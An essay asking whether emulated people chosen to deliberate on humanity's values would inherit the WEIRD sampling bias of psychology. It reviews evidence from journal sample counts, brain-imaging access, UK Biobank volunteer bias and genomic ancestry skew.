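# WEIRD samples in behavioral science and the choice of emulated people to deliberate on humanity's values

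## Emulated deliberators and the problem of unrepresentative samples

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for making a computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Some writers on the long-term future have proposed that emulated people, running much faster than biological brains, could think through what humanity should value before humanity does anything it can't undo. One difficulty with this proposal is familiar from psychology. For decades, psychologists drew conclusions about "humans" from experiments on people in a few rich Western countries, many of them students. When researchers repeated the experiments elsewhere, the results often differed. If the same sort of people were the first to have their brains scanned, a verdict on humanity's values could rest on the same mistake.

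### What an emulation would be

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes the method that many people expect to work first. Technicians freeze a brain and record, layer by layer, where the neurons are and how they connect, which destroys the brain. They then load this information into a computer model that also captures how neurons behave. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, add an earlier stage in which researchers record the living brain's activity, because a map of the connections doesn't show how the cells behave.

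They also sharply distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches the brain's outputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions well enough, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there wasn't one. This difference matters for moral deliberation because the goal is to learn what people would conclude about questions they have never considered.

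No emulation of a human exists. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses (the connections between neurons) is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, researchers had fully checked 104 neurons among the roughly 16,000 cells in that piece. Scientists can map every synapse of a roundworm with 302 neurons, but a human brain has around 86 billion, and University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* says a full map at that scale is far beyond present technical and economic means. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* are more optimistic, and both predict a human emulation within a few decades. They shouldn't count as independent forecasts, because both involve people who worked on the 2025 report.

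An emulated brain would also have to keep working long enough to deliberate. Most existing models hold the strength of every connection fixed, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo with many estimates worked out using a language model. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form memories. Centuries of moral reflection would depend on the slow changes in synapses that neuroscientists understand least. The memo compares the effects of errors in modelling those changes to those of chronic drug use, with the person still recognisable but altered in learning, emotions and personality. Such errors would distort the deliberation even if the panel's members were perfectly chosen.

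### The long reflection, and why speed matters to it

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out its values before making irreversible decisions about the far future. The philosopher William MacAskill discussed it in a 2018 interview, which is on the reading list in *What is the "long reflection"?*, and Toby Ord made it the second of three steps in his book *The Precipice* (2020). In the passages that *What is existential security* quotes, Ord proposes that humanity first reach a position where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low, then carry out the long reflection, and only then set about achieving its potential.

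A long deliberation on humanity's values requires everyone to hold off from certain decisions, perhaps for centuries, and a single impatient party could undermine the process. Emulation seems to offer a way around this because a computer model need not run at biological speed. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) in which Nick Bostrom imagines an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed and writing a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it gets through a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. At the slower speed, a thousand years of moral thought would take a little over five weeks.

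Adding more thinkers would not have the same effect. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, distinguishes computing tasks that can be split among many processors from tasks in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding processors cannot make a task of the second kind faster than its longest chain of steps allows. Much of moral argument seems to be of this kind, because someone proposes a principle, someone else finds a counterexample, and the next principle has to take that counterexample into account.

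It is unclear whether emulations could run at the speeds Bostrom describes. A model has to update its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and every chip must finish before the next step can start. At ten times human speed, this leaves ten microseconds per step, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the computation alone takes about eleven. The memo therefore puts the ceiling at roughly five times human speed, so a thousand years of thought would take two hundred. The largest simulation it cites, with 86 billion simplified neurons, ran at about 1/120 of real time. The ceiling reflects the limits of current chips and the links between them. Sandberg puts today's computers about five orders of magnitude below the physical limits on switching speed, so the very fast panel is at least not absurd as a long-run prospect.

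### The WEIRD label

Nobody could emulate everyone at the start, so the proposal needs a panel of deliberators whose conclusions are meant to represent humanity's. It therefore needs some reason to think that a few people can represent the rest.

In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) examined how well the narrow group of people studied in the behavioral sciences represents humanity. They coined "WEIRD" for the Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies that supply most research subjects. They reviewed research on perception, fairness, cooperation, moral reasoning and several other topics, and found that WEIRD subjects were frequently outliers. They expect the full list of human similarities to be long, but argue that researchers can't tell which traits belong on it by studying one sort of person.

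A visual illusion shows this more clearly than a moral example, because few people expect culture to affect how we see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outward and the other has them pointing inward. Henrich and colleagues recount that in the 1960s a team of anthropologists and psychologists tested people in 16 societies, adjusting the lines until each viewer judged them equal. Americans needed the largest adjustment, while some foragers hardly saw the illusion.

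Henrich has attached three cautions to the WEIRD label, and all of them bear on panels. First, the label does not divide the world into two groups. An accountant in Osaka and a forager in Tanzania both fall outside it, and there is no reason to expect them to agree, so a few "non-WEIRD" seats would not make a panel representative. Second, populations do not fall on a single scale from more to less WEIRD, and one near the middle of the human range on one moral question may be far from it on the next. Third, the label is not a theory of why populations differ. The 2010 review takes no position on whether the differences come from culture, environment or genes. Anyone planning a panel would need to know, because whether long reflection would remove a difference presumably depends on what produced it.

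### The warning as an argument

Applied to emulated deliberators, the warning has three premises:

1. Brain scanning reaches some people before others.
2. Those people differ morally from the rest of humanity.
3. The difference survives into the panel's conclusions.

If all three premises hold, the panel reaches a different conclusion than a representative panel would. The first concerns skew, the difference between a group's share of the panel and its share of humanity. A group with a tenth of the world's people and half the seats has a skew of 40 percentage points. The second concerns the gap, the difference between two groups' average answers to the same question. Skew does no harm on a question where the gap is zero.

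Cost is the main support for the first premise. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) uses $100 billion as the budget for mapping one human brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a lower figure of about $4 billion, but this assumes 16,000 microscopes running for a year, and nobody has yet built that kind of microscope in such numbers. Running the emulations is expensive too. On the memo's central estimate, one percent of the AI chips projected for the end of 2027 would support about fifty emulations at once. These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but they suggest a first group of tens of people rather than millions.

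An obvious reply is that the panel could wait. Ord's plan puts the long reflection after humanity has reached safety, so there should be time to scan a broad range of people before anyone starts deliberating. But starting too early matters more the faster the panel runs. At five times human speed, a thousand years of thinking takes two centuries, and the panel can take in new members throughout. At ten thousand times human speed, it takes about five weeks, so on a one-year scanning schedule nobody else would arrive before the panel finished. The speed that makes emulation attractive for the long reflection also makes it more likely that the first people scanned will settle things alone.

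On the second premise, *3. Uploading* observes that uploaded people would not share one set of values, because humans don't. But the premise needs the early group to differ from everyone else on average, and random disagreement among individuals would not produce that. Destructive scanning might, because of who would volunteer for it. Chalmers distinguishes people who think a person survives if their psychology continues from people who think survival requires the living brain or body. The first group can regard scanning as a way of surviving, while the second is likely to regard it as death. Chalmers leans towards the first view but says he would still hesitate. Opinions on this probably correlate with religion and much else, so even a free offer open to the whole world would draw an unrepresentative group.

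The third premise is the hardest to assess, since nobody has watched people deliberate for centuries. The differences might shrink as members corrected each other's factual mistakes and heard unfamiliar arguments, or members who began with the same assumptions might become surer of them. Sandberg warns that fast decisions may rest on little data. A very fast panel is an extreme case, since it gets only five weeks of news and replies from outside during a thousand years of its own thinking. That seems to make members more likely to keep the views they started with.

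### When a narrow sample is good enough

Henrich and colleagues give two conditions under which a researcher could reasonably generalize from a narrow sample. One is that there are good empirical reasons to think diverse populations vary little on the question being studied. In that case any group will do, and the second premise fails. The other is that the sample comes from near the centre of the human distribution. Populations may then vary a great deal, but the result should still be close to what is typical of the species.

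An American sample fails both tests for the Müller-Lyer illusion, because people vary in how strongly they experience it and Americans are at one end of the range. Each moral question needs the same check separately, since there is no single scale on which a group could be central for all of them. There is some reason to doubt that values meet the first condition, that people vary little. The 2010 review left out personal values because researchers already expect them to vary, and covered only traits that researchers had assumed were universal. Defenders of a panel on values would therefore have to show that variation is small. A group that meets the second condition, being central, can indicate where the middle of human opinion lies, but not how widely opinion spreads or whether it clusters in two camps with hardly anyone between them.

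### Two jobs for a panel

The three premises imply only that a skewed panel would reach different conclusions. Whether those conclusions would be worse depends on what the panel is for.

If the panel's job is to report what humanity values, skew is an ordinary sampling error, like phoning only homeowners for a poll. Choosing more people in the same way repeats the error. Weighting the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily can help, but only if the panel includes some of their members, and one herder is weak evidence of what all herders think. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that if values vary so much that one emulation is unrepresentative, the organisers must destroy proportionally more brains. The memo also raises the objection that researchers can interview living people without killing them. The best answer is probably that interviews record what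 people think now, while the panel is supposed to find out what they would think after long reflection. This version of the job is also the hardest to check, because no biological person has thought about anything for a thousand years, so there is nobody to compare the emulation with.

Now suppose that moral questions have correct answers and that the panel's job is to find them. (If they have none, only the first job remains.) A skewed panel might do this well, just as number theorists can produce sound proofs without being representative of humanity. Skew would matter only where it hid a consideration or biased the members' judgment. People who have spent their lives among strangers and contracts might never think of an obligation between kin that a herder would quickly raise. Bias is harder to spot. Philosophers commonly test a principle against intuitions about particular cases, and if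 every member shares an intuition that most of humanity lacks, the panel may treat it as a fixed point and reject sound principles that conflict with it. Moral philosophy has no check as decisive as going through a proof line by line, so the comparison with number theory somewhat overstates how reliable the panel would be.

The two conditions mean something different for this second job. Wide variation across populations shows that an intuition is not obvious to everyone, but it does not show who is right. A panel from the exact centre of the human range could still miss a consideration that only people at the edge have noticed.

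## Whom psychology studied, and what changed after the warning

Psychologists had complained for decades that their field relied on American students, without changing much. The complaint became harder to dismiss when *The neglected 95%* (Arnett, 2008) recorded where authors worked and where their samples came from in six leading journals of the American Psychological Association (APA), each covering a different branch of psychology. Henrich and colleagues used Arnett's figures for 2003 to 2007 in their 2010 review. The United States supplied 68% of the subjects, and Western industrialized countries together (North America, Europe, Australia and Israel) supplied 96%, with only 12% of the world's people. In Neuroanthropology's *We agree it’s WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010), a writer who already distrusted psychology for this reason still found the evidence "pretty staggering".

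Arnett counted samples, although the review refers to subjects. An article reporting five American studies and one Canadian study counted once for each country, and a study of forty students counted as much as a survey of four thousand people. So the 68% measures how often researchers drew on Americans, which may differ from the share of all participants who were American.

Henrich and colleagues also estimate that a randomly chosen American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times likelier to be a research participant than a randomly chosen person outside the West. They don't show their working, but Arnett's figures give roughly this result. In one of the six journals, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 67% of the American samples consisted only of undergraduates on psychology courses. If that were true of all the American samples, such students would make up 0.68 × 0.67,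 or about 46%, of everyone studied. People outside the West made up 4%. Assuming 15 million American undergraduates and 5.7 billion people outside the West, the ratio of their chances is

$$\frac{0.46 / 15\text{ million}}{0.04 / 5.7\text{ billion}} \approx 4{,}400$$

If they made the estimate this way, it is too high for psychology as a whole. In *The Neglected 95% Revisited*, Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2020) reviewed the same six journals for 2014 to 2018 and found that student samples were uncommon in the other five. But even a tenth of the original figure would be an enormous difference.

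### Recruiting whoever was near

Where researchers worked helps explain whom they studied. In Arnett's count, 73% of first authors worked at American universities and 99% at Western ones. Thalmayer and colleagues later found similar shares of American first authors and American samples within individual journals: 78% and 77% in the *Journal of Family Psychology*, and 57% and 55% in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*. Their method accounts for some of this match, because when an article didn't say where its participants came from and all its authors worked in one country, they assumed the participants came from there too. Still, the simplest explanation is that researchers recruited whoever was near, which on a campus usually means students. Studies outside the United States relied on students too, and 80% of the non-American samples in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*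 consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates.

Henrich and colleagues cite a 1997 survey in which the United States accounted for 70% of citations in psychology, a larger share than in any of the 19 other sciences surveyed. Its share in chemistry was only 37%. Such an imbalance would matter less in chemistry than in psychology, because molecules behave the same way in every country.

Researchers can recruit students without assuming that they are typical of humanity. The mistake usually comes when they write up the results. Henrich and colleagues describe articles in *Nature* and *Science* that extend findings from undergraduates to the whole species, often in the title, and typically without even a cautionary footnote. They also repeat Arnett's remark that psychologists would bristle if journals added "American undergraduate psychology students" to their names.

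An hour of a student's time is cheap, so travelling to the Amazon could multiply the cost of a psychology experiment. Mapping one human brain for emulation would cost billions of dollars, so a plane ticket from anywhere in the world would add almost nothing to the bill. A scanning project would therefore have less financial reason than a psychologist to choose people nearby, although it might still find them easier to reach and persuade.

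### What the 2010 review tested

Narrow samples would have done little harm if people everywhere responded alike. To find out whether they do, Henrich and colleagues reviewed studies that had compared populations, in four steps: industrialized societies with small-scale ones, Western with non-Western industrialized societies, Americans with other Westerners, and university-educated Americans with other Americans. The people psychologists usually studied were unusual at every step. The evidence was thin in places, because large comparative projects were rare and on some topics the review relies on collections of studies that each compared two or three populations.

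The review was about supposed universals, so it left out personal values, which several large projects had already mapped across countries. It also left out personality, mental illness and practices found in all societies, such as trade and kinship systems. Its findings are therefore not evidence that Americans value different things from everyone else.

Assuming that values vary more than vision does isn't enough to fill this gap. According to the review, researchers expect values to vary "across individuals, and by extension, societies", but variation across individuals doesn't imply variation across societies. Two countries could contain the same mixture of opinions, with bitter disagreement inside each and no gap between their averages, and then it wouldn't matter which of them supplied the panel. The review's material on fairness and moral reasoning is closer to what a panel would discuss,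 but how someone divides money with a stranger in an experiment is only indirect evidence of what that person thinks humanity should value. To support a claim about humanity's values, the 2010 findings would have to be supplemented with direct comparisons of moral judgments and some reason to think that the differences would remain after reflection.

The review does make a good case that anyone who generalizes from a narrow sample has to supply the evidence for doing so. Undark's *Psychology Still Skews Western and Affluent. Can It Be Fixed?* quotes its observation that researchers would probably worry about generalizing if all their data came from the Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian Amazon. Likewise, hardly anyone would let a panel of fifty emulated Tsimane settle humanity's values without first asking whether other people would agree with them, and we should ask the same about fifty emulated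 Californians.

### The counts since 2010

Several researchers have since repeated Arnett's count of samples. *Toward a psychology of Homo sapiens* (Rad, Martingano and Ginges, 2018) covered *Psychological Science*, the flagship journal of the Association for Psychological Science, for 2014 and three issues of 2017. *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants* (Awad, 2025) added the first three months of 2023. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues, 2026) covered 661 quantitative articles published from 2021 to 2023 in five journals of the British Psychological Society.

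| Count | Journals and years | Samples | American | Outside the West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnett | Six APA journals, 2003–2007 | not given | 68% | 4% |
| Thalmayer and colleagues | The same six, 2014–2018 | 3,587 | 62% | 6% |
| Rad and colleagues | *Psychological Science*, 2014 | 447 | over half | 10% |
| Rad and colleagues | *Psychological Science*, part of 2017 | 98 | over half | 10% |
| Awad | *Psychological Science*, early 2023 | 69 | not given | 9% |
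| Petrutiu and colleagues | Five British journals, 2021–2023 | 1,293 | 18% | 19% |

In Arnett's six journals, the American share of samples fell from 68% to 62% in about a decade, while the European share rose by four percentage points. The share for all Western countries went from 96% to about 94%. Africa, Latin America and the Middle East still had 1% or less each. These figures count each country once per article. When Thalmayer and colleagues counted every sample instead, the American share was 67%. Jia (2026), in *Global minds and local contexts*, compares this 67% with Arnett's 68% and concludes that American dominance is largely unchanged. But Arnett didn't count every sample, so the fair comparison is with 62%.

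The figures for *Psychological Science* are consistent with no change, though they can't rule out a modest one. Awad's 9% is about six samples out of 69, and one more would have made it 10%. A different problem affects 2017. According to de Almeida, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *To Whom National Culture Matters*, Rad and colleagues found that the Western share of samples fell from 78.4% in 2014 to 70.9% in 2017. Over the same period, the share of articles that didn't say which country their participants came from rose from 11.4% to 23.4%. The apparent progress may just be missing information. (The three figures for 2017 add up to more than 100%, so they can't all be shares of the same total.)

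The British journals look much better, with 19% of their samples from outside the West, three times the APA journals' share. Part of the difference arises because Petrutiu and colleagues count Eastern Europe as non-Western and Arnett did not. Without Eastern Europe, the 19% becomes 14%. Another 13% of the samples had no stated country. Petrutiu and colleagues suspect that many of these were Western, since people tend not to mention what they regard as normal, and calculate that the West's true share could be as high as 80%, still well below the APA journals' 94%. It is hard to say whether the British journals have done something right or psychology improved between the two periods.

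The clearest change is that psychologists rely less on students, who fell from 67% to 39% of American samples in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. But the replacements came mostly from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small online tasks for pay, which supplied over 40% of the American samples from 2014 to 2018. Thalmayer and colleagues note that its workers are younger, more educated, less religious and more liberal than the general population. These differences might not matter much in a study of memory, but they matter more when choosing people to deliberate about values, because people who differ in religion and politics probably also disagree about morality.

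None of these figures is a headcount. The entry on WEIRD in OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, states that over 90% of experimental "participants" come from the United States, Canada and a few Western European countries, but one of the works it cites is by Rad and colleagues, who counted samples. A headcount could look completely different, because a website of moral dilemmas that Awad helped to run attracted over ten million people from more than 230 countries and territories, and would probably outweigh all the other studies in the table combined. Authors' affiliations don't reliably show where samples came from either. In the British journals, 82% of first authors worked at Western institutions, while 68% of the samples were definitely Western.

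De Almeida and colleagues counted the names of countries in 78,105 titles and abstracts from 69 journals, mostly in social psychology. Between 1990 and 2020, the proportion mentioning Asia, Africa, Latin America or the Middle East rose, while the proportion mentioning the United States fell slightly. Psychologists may have studied more people in those regions, or they may have become more willing to name the country, which earlier research found that Western authors often leave out.

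### Objections to the label and to the counts

Some criticism of "WEIRD" concerns how researchers have used the term. According to OECS, they have argued about which countries qualify and built composite scores from the acronym's five traits, despite the cautions of the term's inventors. One alternative is a tool that uses global surveys to estimate the cultural distance between any two populations. This would be more useful for assembling a panel, since it could identify members who are culturally distant from one another as well as from Americans. But it averages over many survey questions, and two populations that are far apart on average may agree on the moral question at hand.

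A more damaging objection is that a sample from a non-Western country may not be very non-Western. Awad points to research showing that highly educated people in other countries resemble Western participants, and adds that surveys conducted only in English select for these people. If so, the last column of the table overstates diversity. He recommends translating the materials and recruiting nationally representative samples. Similarly, forty emulated professors from forty countries would look diverse if counted by nationality, but they might agree with one another far more than their compatriots would.

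A count of countries doesn't capture the variety among Americans, but American samples don't seem to have become more varied. Thalmayer and colleagues report that the share of American samples made up mostly of ethnic minorities fell from 23% in 2007 to 15% in 2014–2018.

The choice of journals also matters, because a handful of prestigious ones could easily miss the work of psychologists outside the United States. Americans now make up only a fifth to a quarter of the world's psychologists, down from an estimated 80% in the 1980s. A team led by Webster checked more journals over a longer period and found a slightly quicker move away from American dominance. Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2021) replied that the team had only separated American from non-American, so its trend might consist largely of Canadians and Germans. The reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it doesn't establish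 which countries account for the trend, and nobody else has done so.

All of these journals publish in English, and de Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists in many countries write about local problems in local languages.

Some psychologists defend convenience samples outright, as J. W. Sherman did in a 2025 article titled *There Is Nothing WEIRD About Basic Research*. A good general argument for this position is that if an experimenter wants to know whether an effect can occur in human beings at all, finding it in one group is enough, and the nearest group will do. The argument doesn't extend to claims about how strong or common an effect is. A panel that reports what humanity values is making a claim about what is common, so this defence doesn't apply to it.

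The comparisons in the 2010 review are open to challenge too. Jia mentions a critical re-evaluation of the Müller-Lyer illusion, probably the review's best-known example. If that example proved wrong, the case for variation in vision would be weaker, but the findings on fairness and moral reasoning come from different experiments and would have to be judged separately.

### Why the warning changed so little

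Psychologists can't have missed the warning. Arnett's article had over 1,300 citations by the time of the repeat count, and Petrutiu and colleagues count more than 17,390 for the 2010 review. Yet Coventry (2026), in *Linguistic diversity and theory in psychological science*, still questions how far practice has changed.

Part of the explanation is that journals and universities mostly didn't adopt the proposed remedies. Arnett made five proposals in 2008, and Thalmayer and colleagues followed up on them. Arnett wanted more editors from outside the United States, but Americans held 82% of editorial board seats in both counts, and in 2018 no board had a member from Africa or the Middle East. None of the six journals had published a special issue edited and written by non-Americans. Thalmayer and colleagues found no APA mentoring programme for foreign authors. Funding for international research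 had improved slightly. The proportion of psychology degrees offering a course on culture had doubled from 33% to 66%, but fewer than 10% required one.

It isn't clear that the remedies would have worked. *Child Development*, a journal outside the six, belongs to a society that had organised special issues and conferences on neglected populations. In 2018, 59% of its first authors were American, about the same share as at *Developmental Psychology*, which had apparently made less effort. This is only one comparison, and the researchers who made it drew only cautious conclusions from it.

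Incentives probably explain more. Psychologists are under pressure to publish quickly, and local participants are the easiest to find. When editors began to discourage student samples, online platforms offered another cheap and convenient group, so researchers could respond to the criticism without travelling. De Almeida and colleagues describe an extra hurdle for researchers outside the West, who must show that their samples matter and why an established theory needs revising, while a Western author can present a result as a finding about people in general. Many researchers outside the West also have heavier teaching loads and less money for research.

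A disagreement about what psychology is for underlies this. In *The neglected 95%, a challenge to psychology's philosophy of science*, Arnett (2009) replied to two supporters and two critics, and identified American psychology's dominant philosophy of science as the problem running through the exchange. A psychologist looking for universal laws of the mind may regard the participants' country as an irrelevant detail. This attitude would help explain why, according to Awad's account of the 2014 articles in *Psychological Science*, 84% of the studies included no suggestion to test their findings in another culture.

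These explanations are plausible, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. They all involve thousands of researchers choosing their samples separately, with no one responsible for the total, which may not be true of a panel. A psychologist in Michigan could fully agree with the 2010 review and still reasonably use students from Michigan for a particular study. The organisers of a panel would choose all its members, so they could decide in advance how many should come from each part of the world. But psychologists can repeat an old experiment in a new country decades later, while the organisers of a fast panel might get no second chance.

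## Who has been brain-scanned, gene-sequenced and recorded online

Psychologists can give questionnaires almost anywhere, but brain imaging and genetics need laboratories and people willing to lie in a scanner or give blood. This makes them closer precedents for emulation. Online text, which language models are trained on, is a useful contrast because most of the people who wrote it never volunteered for research.

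### Whose brains researchers have imaged

Joan Chiao and Bobby Cheon answered the 2010 WEIRD review with *The weirdest brains in the world*, a commentary on neuroscience. According to a summary of the exchange from EPFL, a Swiss university, 90% of neuroscience samples came from the same few countries that dominated psychology.

Duncan and Rae (2024) made a much larger count in *Geographical and economic influences on neuroimaging modality choice*. They searched 20 journals and found 49,710 imaging articles from January 2010 to June 2023 whose country and imaging method they could identify. European groups wrote 20,567 of them and African groups wrote 43. Duncan and Rae say that Europe and North America each produced more than the rest of the world combined. They must mean the world outside both regions, since Europe's share was only 41%. The two regions together therefore produced at least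 70% of the articles. East Asia has been catching up since 2020, but no other underrepresented region has.

The difference between 90% and 70% isn't evidence of progress, because Duncan and Rae recorded where the last-named author worked, not where the participants lived. Some of the articles were about animals. Others reused public data, so a group in Taipei could publish a study of American brains without scanning anyone. Participants are harder to count because researchers often don't describe them. *Demographic reporting across a decade of neuroimaging* reviewed 408 American brain MRI studies from 2010 to 2020 and found that 10% reported the participants' race and 4% their ethnicity.

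*Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) comes closer to counting the people in the images. It traced the origin of images used in contests between medical AI systems. North America's share was 15.9 times its share of the world's population, Europe's was 7.9 times, Asia's was about half, and Africa's was about a tenth. These figures are somewhat high because a contest with images from several continents counts once for each, and they cover every organ, not just the brain. Public collections of African brain scans can be very small. *Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?* (2026) relied on scans of 50 people in Nigeria and 146 sets of scans from other clinics in Sub-Saharan Africa, and the second collection didn't record anyone's age or sex.

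Much of this follows from where the scanners are. Chetcuti and Chilungulo (2025), in *Case-based review of low-field MRI in resource-constrained settings*, cite about 126 MRI units in all low-income countries and 32,814 in high-income ones. High-income countries have roughly twice as many people, so the difference per person is more than a hundredfold. *Pediatric Stroke in Asia and Africa* gives averages of 1.06 units per million people in Africa, 4.31 in Asia and 19.73 in Europe. It also reports that many African scanners are weak or obsolete, and that in Ghana and Tanzania most advanced equipment is near the largest cities. A study that recruited around those scanners would miss the countryside as well as most of the continent. Access to scanners depends on a country's wealth rather than on whether it is Western, though. *Low field, high impact* gives figures of about 55 scanners per million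 people in Japan and 39 in the United States.

Duncan and Rae also found that a country's research spending predicted its number of imaging articles better than its income per person did. The comparison slightly favours research spending, which they measured as a national total, so it grows with population while income per person doesn't. Their finding about methods is more informative. MRI made up a larger share of a country's imaging research where research budgets were larger, while EEG, which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and costs much less, showed the opposite pattern. (The evidence on EEG weakened when they used the first author's country instead of the last author's.)

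Cheaper equipment can help researchers study people they usually miss, and *Socioeconomic Factors in Brain Research* proposes portable MRI for this purpose. The hospital in Malawi where Chetcuti and Chilungulo work has a portable scanner that weighs about 140 kilograms, runs from a wall socket and takes a day to learn to use. But the hospital's paediatric teams scanned only 31 children with it in 32 months, and Malawi has about one radiologist for every seven million people. A portable scanner also wouldn't help an emulation project much, because it can find an abscess or a skull fracture but its resolution is far too low to show a synapse.

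### When the sample changes the finding

A skewed sample doesn't distort results if people's brains are alike in the respect being studied. LeWinn, Sheridan and colleagues (2017), in *Sample composition alters associations between age and brain structure*, tested whether they are, using scans of 1,162 American children aged 3 to 18. The children's parents were unusually well educated, with 35% having studied beyond a college degree, against 11% nationally. White children were underrepresented, which is less typical of skewed samples. They made up 42% of the sample, against 70% in the census data. LeWinn and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented kinds of children so that the sample matched the census on race, sex, parental education and income. They then compared how brain structure changed with age with and without the weights.

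The surface area of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) peaked at 12.1 years without weights and at 9.7 with them. The thickness of the cortex declined at almost the same rate either way, by about 0.03 millimetres a year. The skew had distorted the estimate for surface area but had little effect on the one for thickness, a difference that would have been hard to predict.

The difference of 2.4 years probably overstates the effect of the weights. The team fitted curves of increasing complexity and adopted a more complex one only if it improved a standard measure of fit by at least 2.5 points. An S-shaped curve easily met this threshold in the weighted data but improved the fit by only 2.1 points in the unweighted data, so the team kept a simpler curve there. Based on the published coefficients, the S-shaped curve would have put the unweighted peak about a year earlier. The remaining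 difference of more than a year is still large for child development.

All these children lived in one country. *Human development, inequality, and their associations with brain structure across 29 countries* pooled scans of 7,962 healthy adults from 145 studies. On average, people in more developed countries had larger hippocampi (structures important for memory) and a larger cortical surface. Schooling, nutrition, disease and differences in how the studies recruited people could all contribute. The results weaken the assumption that healthy brains from rich countries are representative of healthy human brains in general, though they don't show that people with a larger cortical surface have different values.

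### Who says yes to a scan

Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank, a large British health database, invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% took part. Everyone invited lived near one of its 22 assessment centres, so lack of equipment can't explain who joined. In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) compared the volunteers with the invited population, using census records for the same areas and age groups. Among the volunteers, 90% owned their homes and 4.4% reported poor health, compared with 74% and 9.3% in the census.

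Relationships between variables often didn't hold here, although researchers sometimes defend such databases by saying that they should hold even if averages are off. Volunteers born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger ones to report poor health, while in the census older people were more likely to. This may be because older people in poor health were especially likely to stay at home.

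Weighting the volunteers to resemble the census removed 87% of this bias on average, but it reduced the effective sample to 32% of its original size. The correction was easier because the weights were based partly on the same variables that van Alten and colleagues were checking. When they left the two variables in each comparison out of the weighting, the correction fell to about 69%. That lower figure is the better guide for correcting a sample's moral opinions, because a census doesn't record those. Even 69% may be optimistic, since health and home ownership are closely tied to the other things a census measures, while views on punishment or the moral status of animals may not be.

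From 2014, UK Biobank invited its members back for MRI scans, so those who were scanned had volunteered twice. Lyall, Quinn and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying bias in psychological and physical health in the UK Biobank*, compared the first 47,920 members scanned with the roughly 450,000 others, using answers from their original visits. Those who later had scans had been healthier, less neurotic and more likely to hold a degree. They lived in areas that were less deprived by 0.21 standard deviations, and they scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on a reasoning test. UK Biobank's members already differed from the public, and the scanned group differed further in the same direction. Volunteering was only part of the reason, since pacemakers ruled out some members and others had died before scanning began.

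Most of these differences are small, but they affected results. A history of heart disease predicted slower reactions about three times as strongly among unscanned members as among scanned ones, though the effect was tiny in both groups. Its link to reasoning test scores differed much less between the groups. A researcher who studied only scanned members would tend to underestimate how strongly poor health is linked to poor thinking.

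### Whose genes researchers have read

A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, searches the DNA of many people for genetic variants that are more common among those with a particular trait. People of European ancestry are well under a fifth of humanity but make up most of the participants. *A standardized framework for representation of ancestry data in genomics studies* surveyed the main catalogue of these studies and found that the European-ancestry share of participants fell from 86% in 2005–2010 to 76% in 2011–2016. *A scientometric review of genome-wide association studies* later put it at 83% overall, leaving out entries with any unrecorded ancestry. *Ethnic, gender and other sociodemographic biases in genome-wide association studies* found the highest share, 91%, but covered only the diseases that do the most harm. The three papers cover different sets of studies, so their figures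 don't show a rising trend, but all of them are above three-quarters.

Geneticists have tried harder than psychologists to fix this. *Bridging genomics' greatest challenge* credits two programmes, the African Genome Variation Project and the H3Africa Consortium, with greatly expanding the data from modern African populations, but concludes that the bias remains. In the catalogue, the African share of participants more than tripled between the two periods, but only from 0.8% to 2.8%. Hispanic and Latin American participants went from 0.1% to 1.2%, and Middle Eastern participants from 0.01% to 0.08%. These gains account for about three of the ten percentage points that Europeans lost. The rest must have gone to Asian participants or to people with mixed or unrecorded ancestry.

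Growth since then has also been slow. In the count of harmful diseases, the fastest-growing group was Hispanic or Latin American, whose representation rose by about 8% a year from 2005 to 2021. At that rate, a group with 1% of the participants would need 30 years to reach 10%. The programmes produced the data they set out to produce, but very large European collections such as UK Biobank were growing at the same time, which made it hard to raise other groups' shares.

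The cost and location of equipment can't be the whole explanation, because sequencing DNA is fairly cheap and samples can be mailed. *Advancing equity in human genomics through tissue-specific multi-ancestry molecular data* puts much of the blame on scientists for doing little to engage with diverse communities. It also points to mistrust within those communities, which doctors and scientists have harmed in the past. Both would be obstacles even for a well-funded emulation project.

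The best-known error concerns polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many variants. According to the scientometric review, these scores have limited portability between populations. Most variants that a GWAS picks out don't cause the trait but sit near one that does, and people usually inherit the two together. How reliably the two occur together depends on ancestry, so a marker that helps predict height in Norwegians may be of little use in Nigerians, even if the underlying biology of height is the same.

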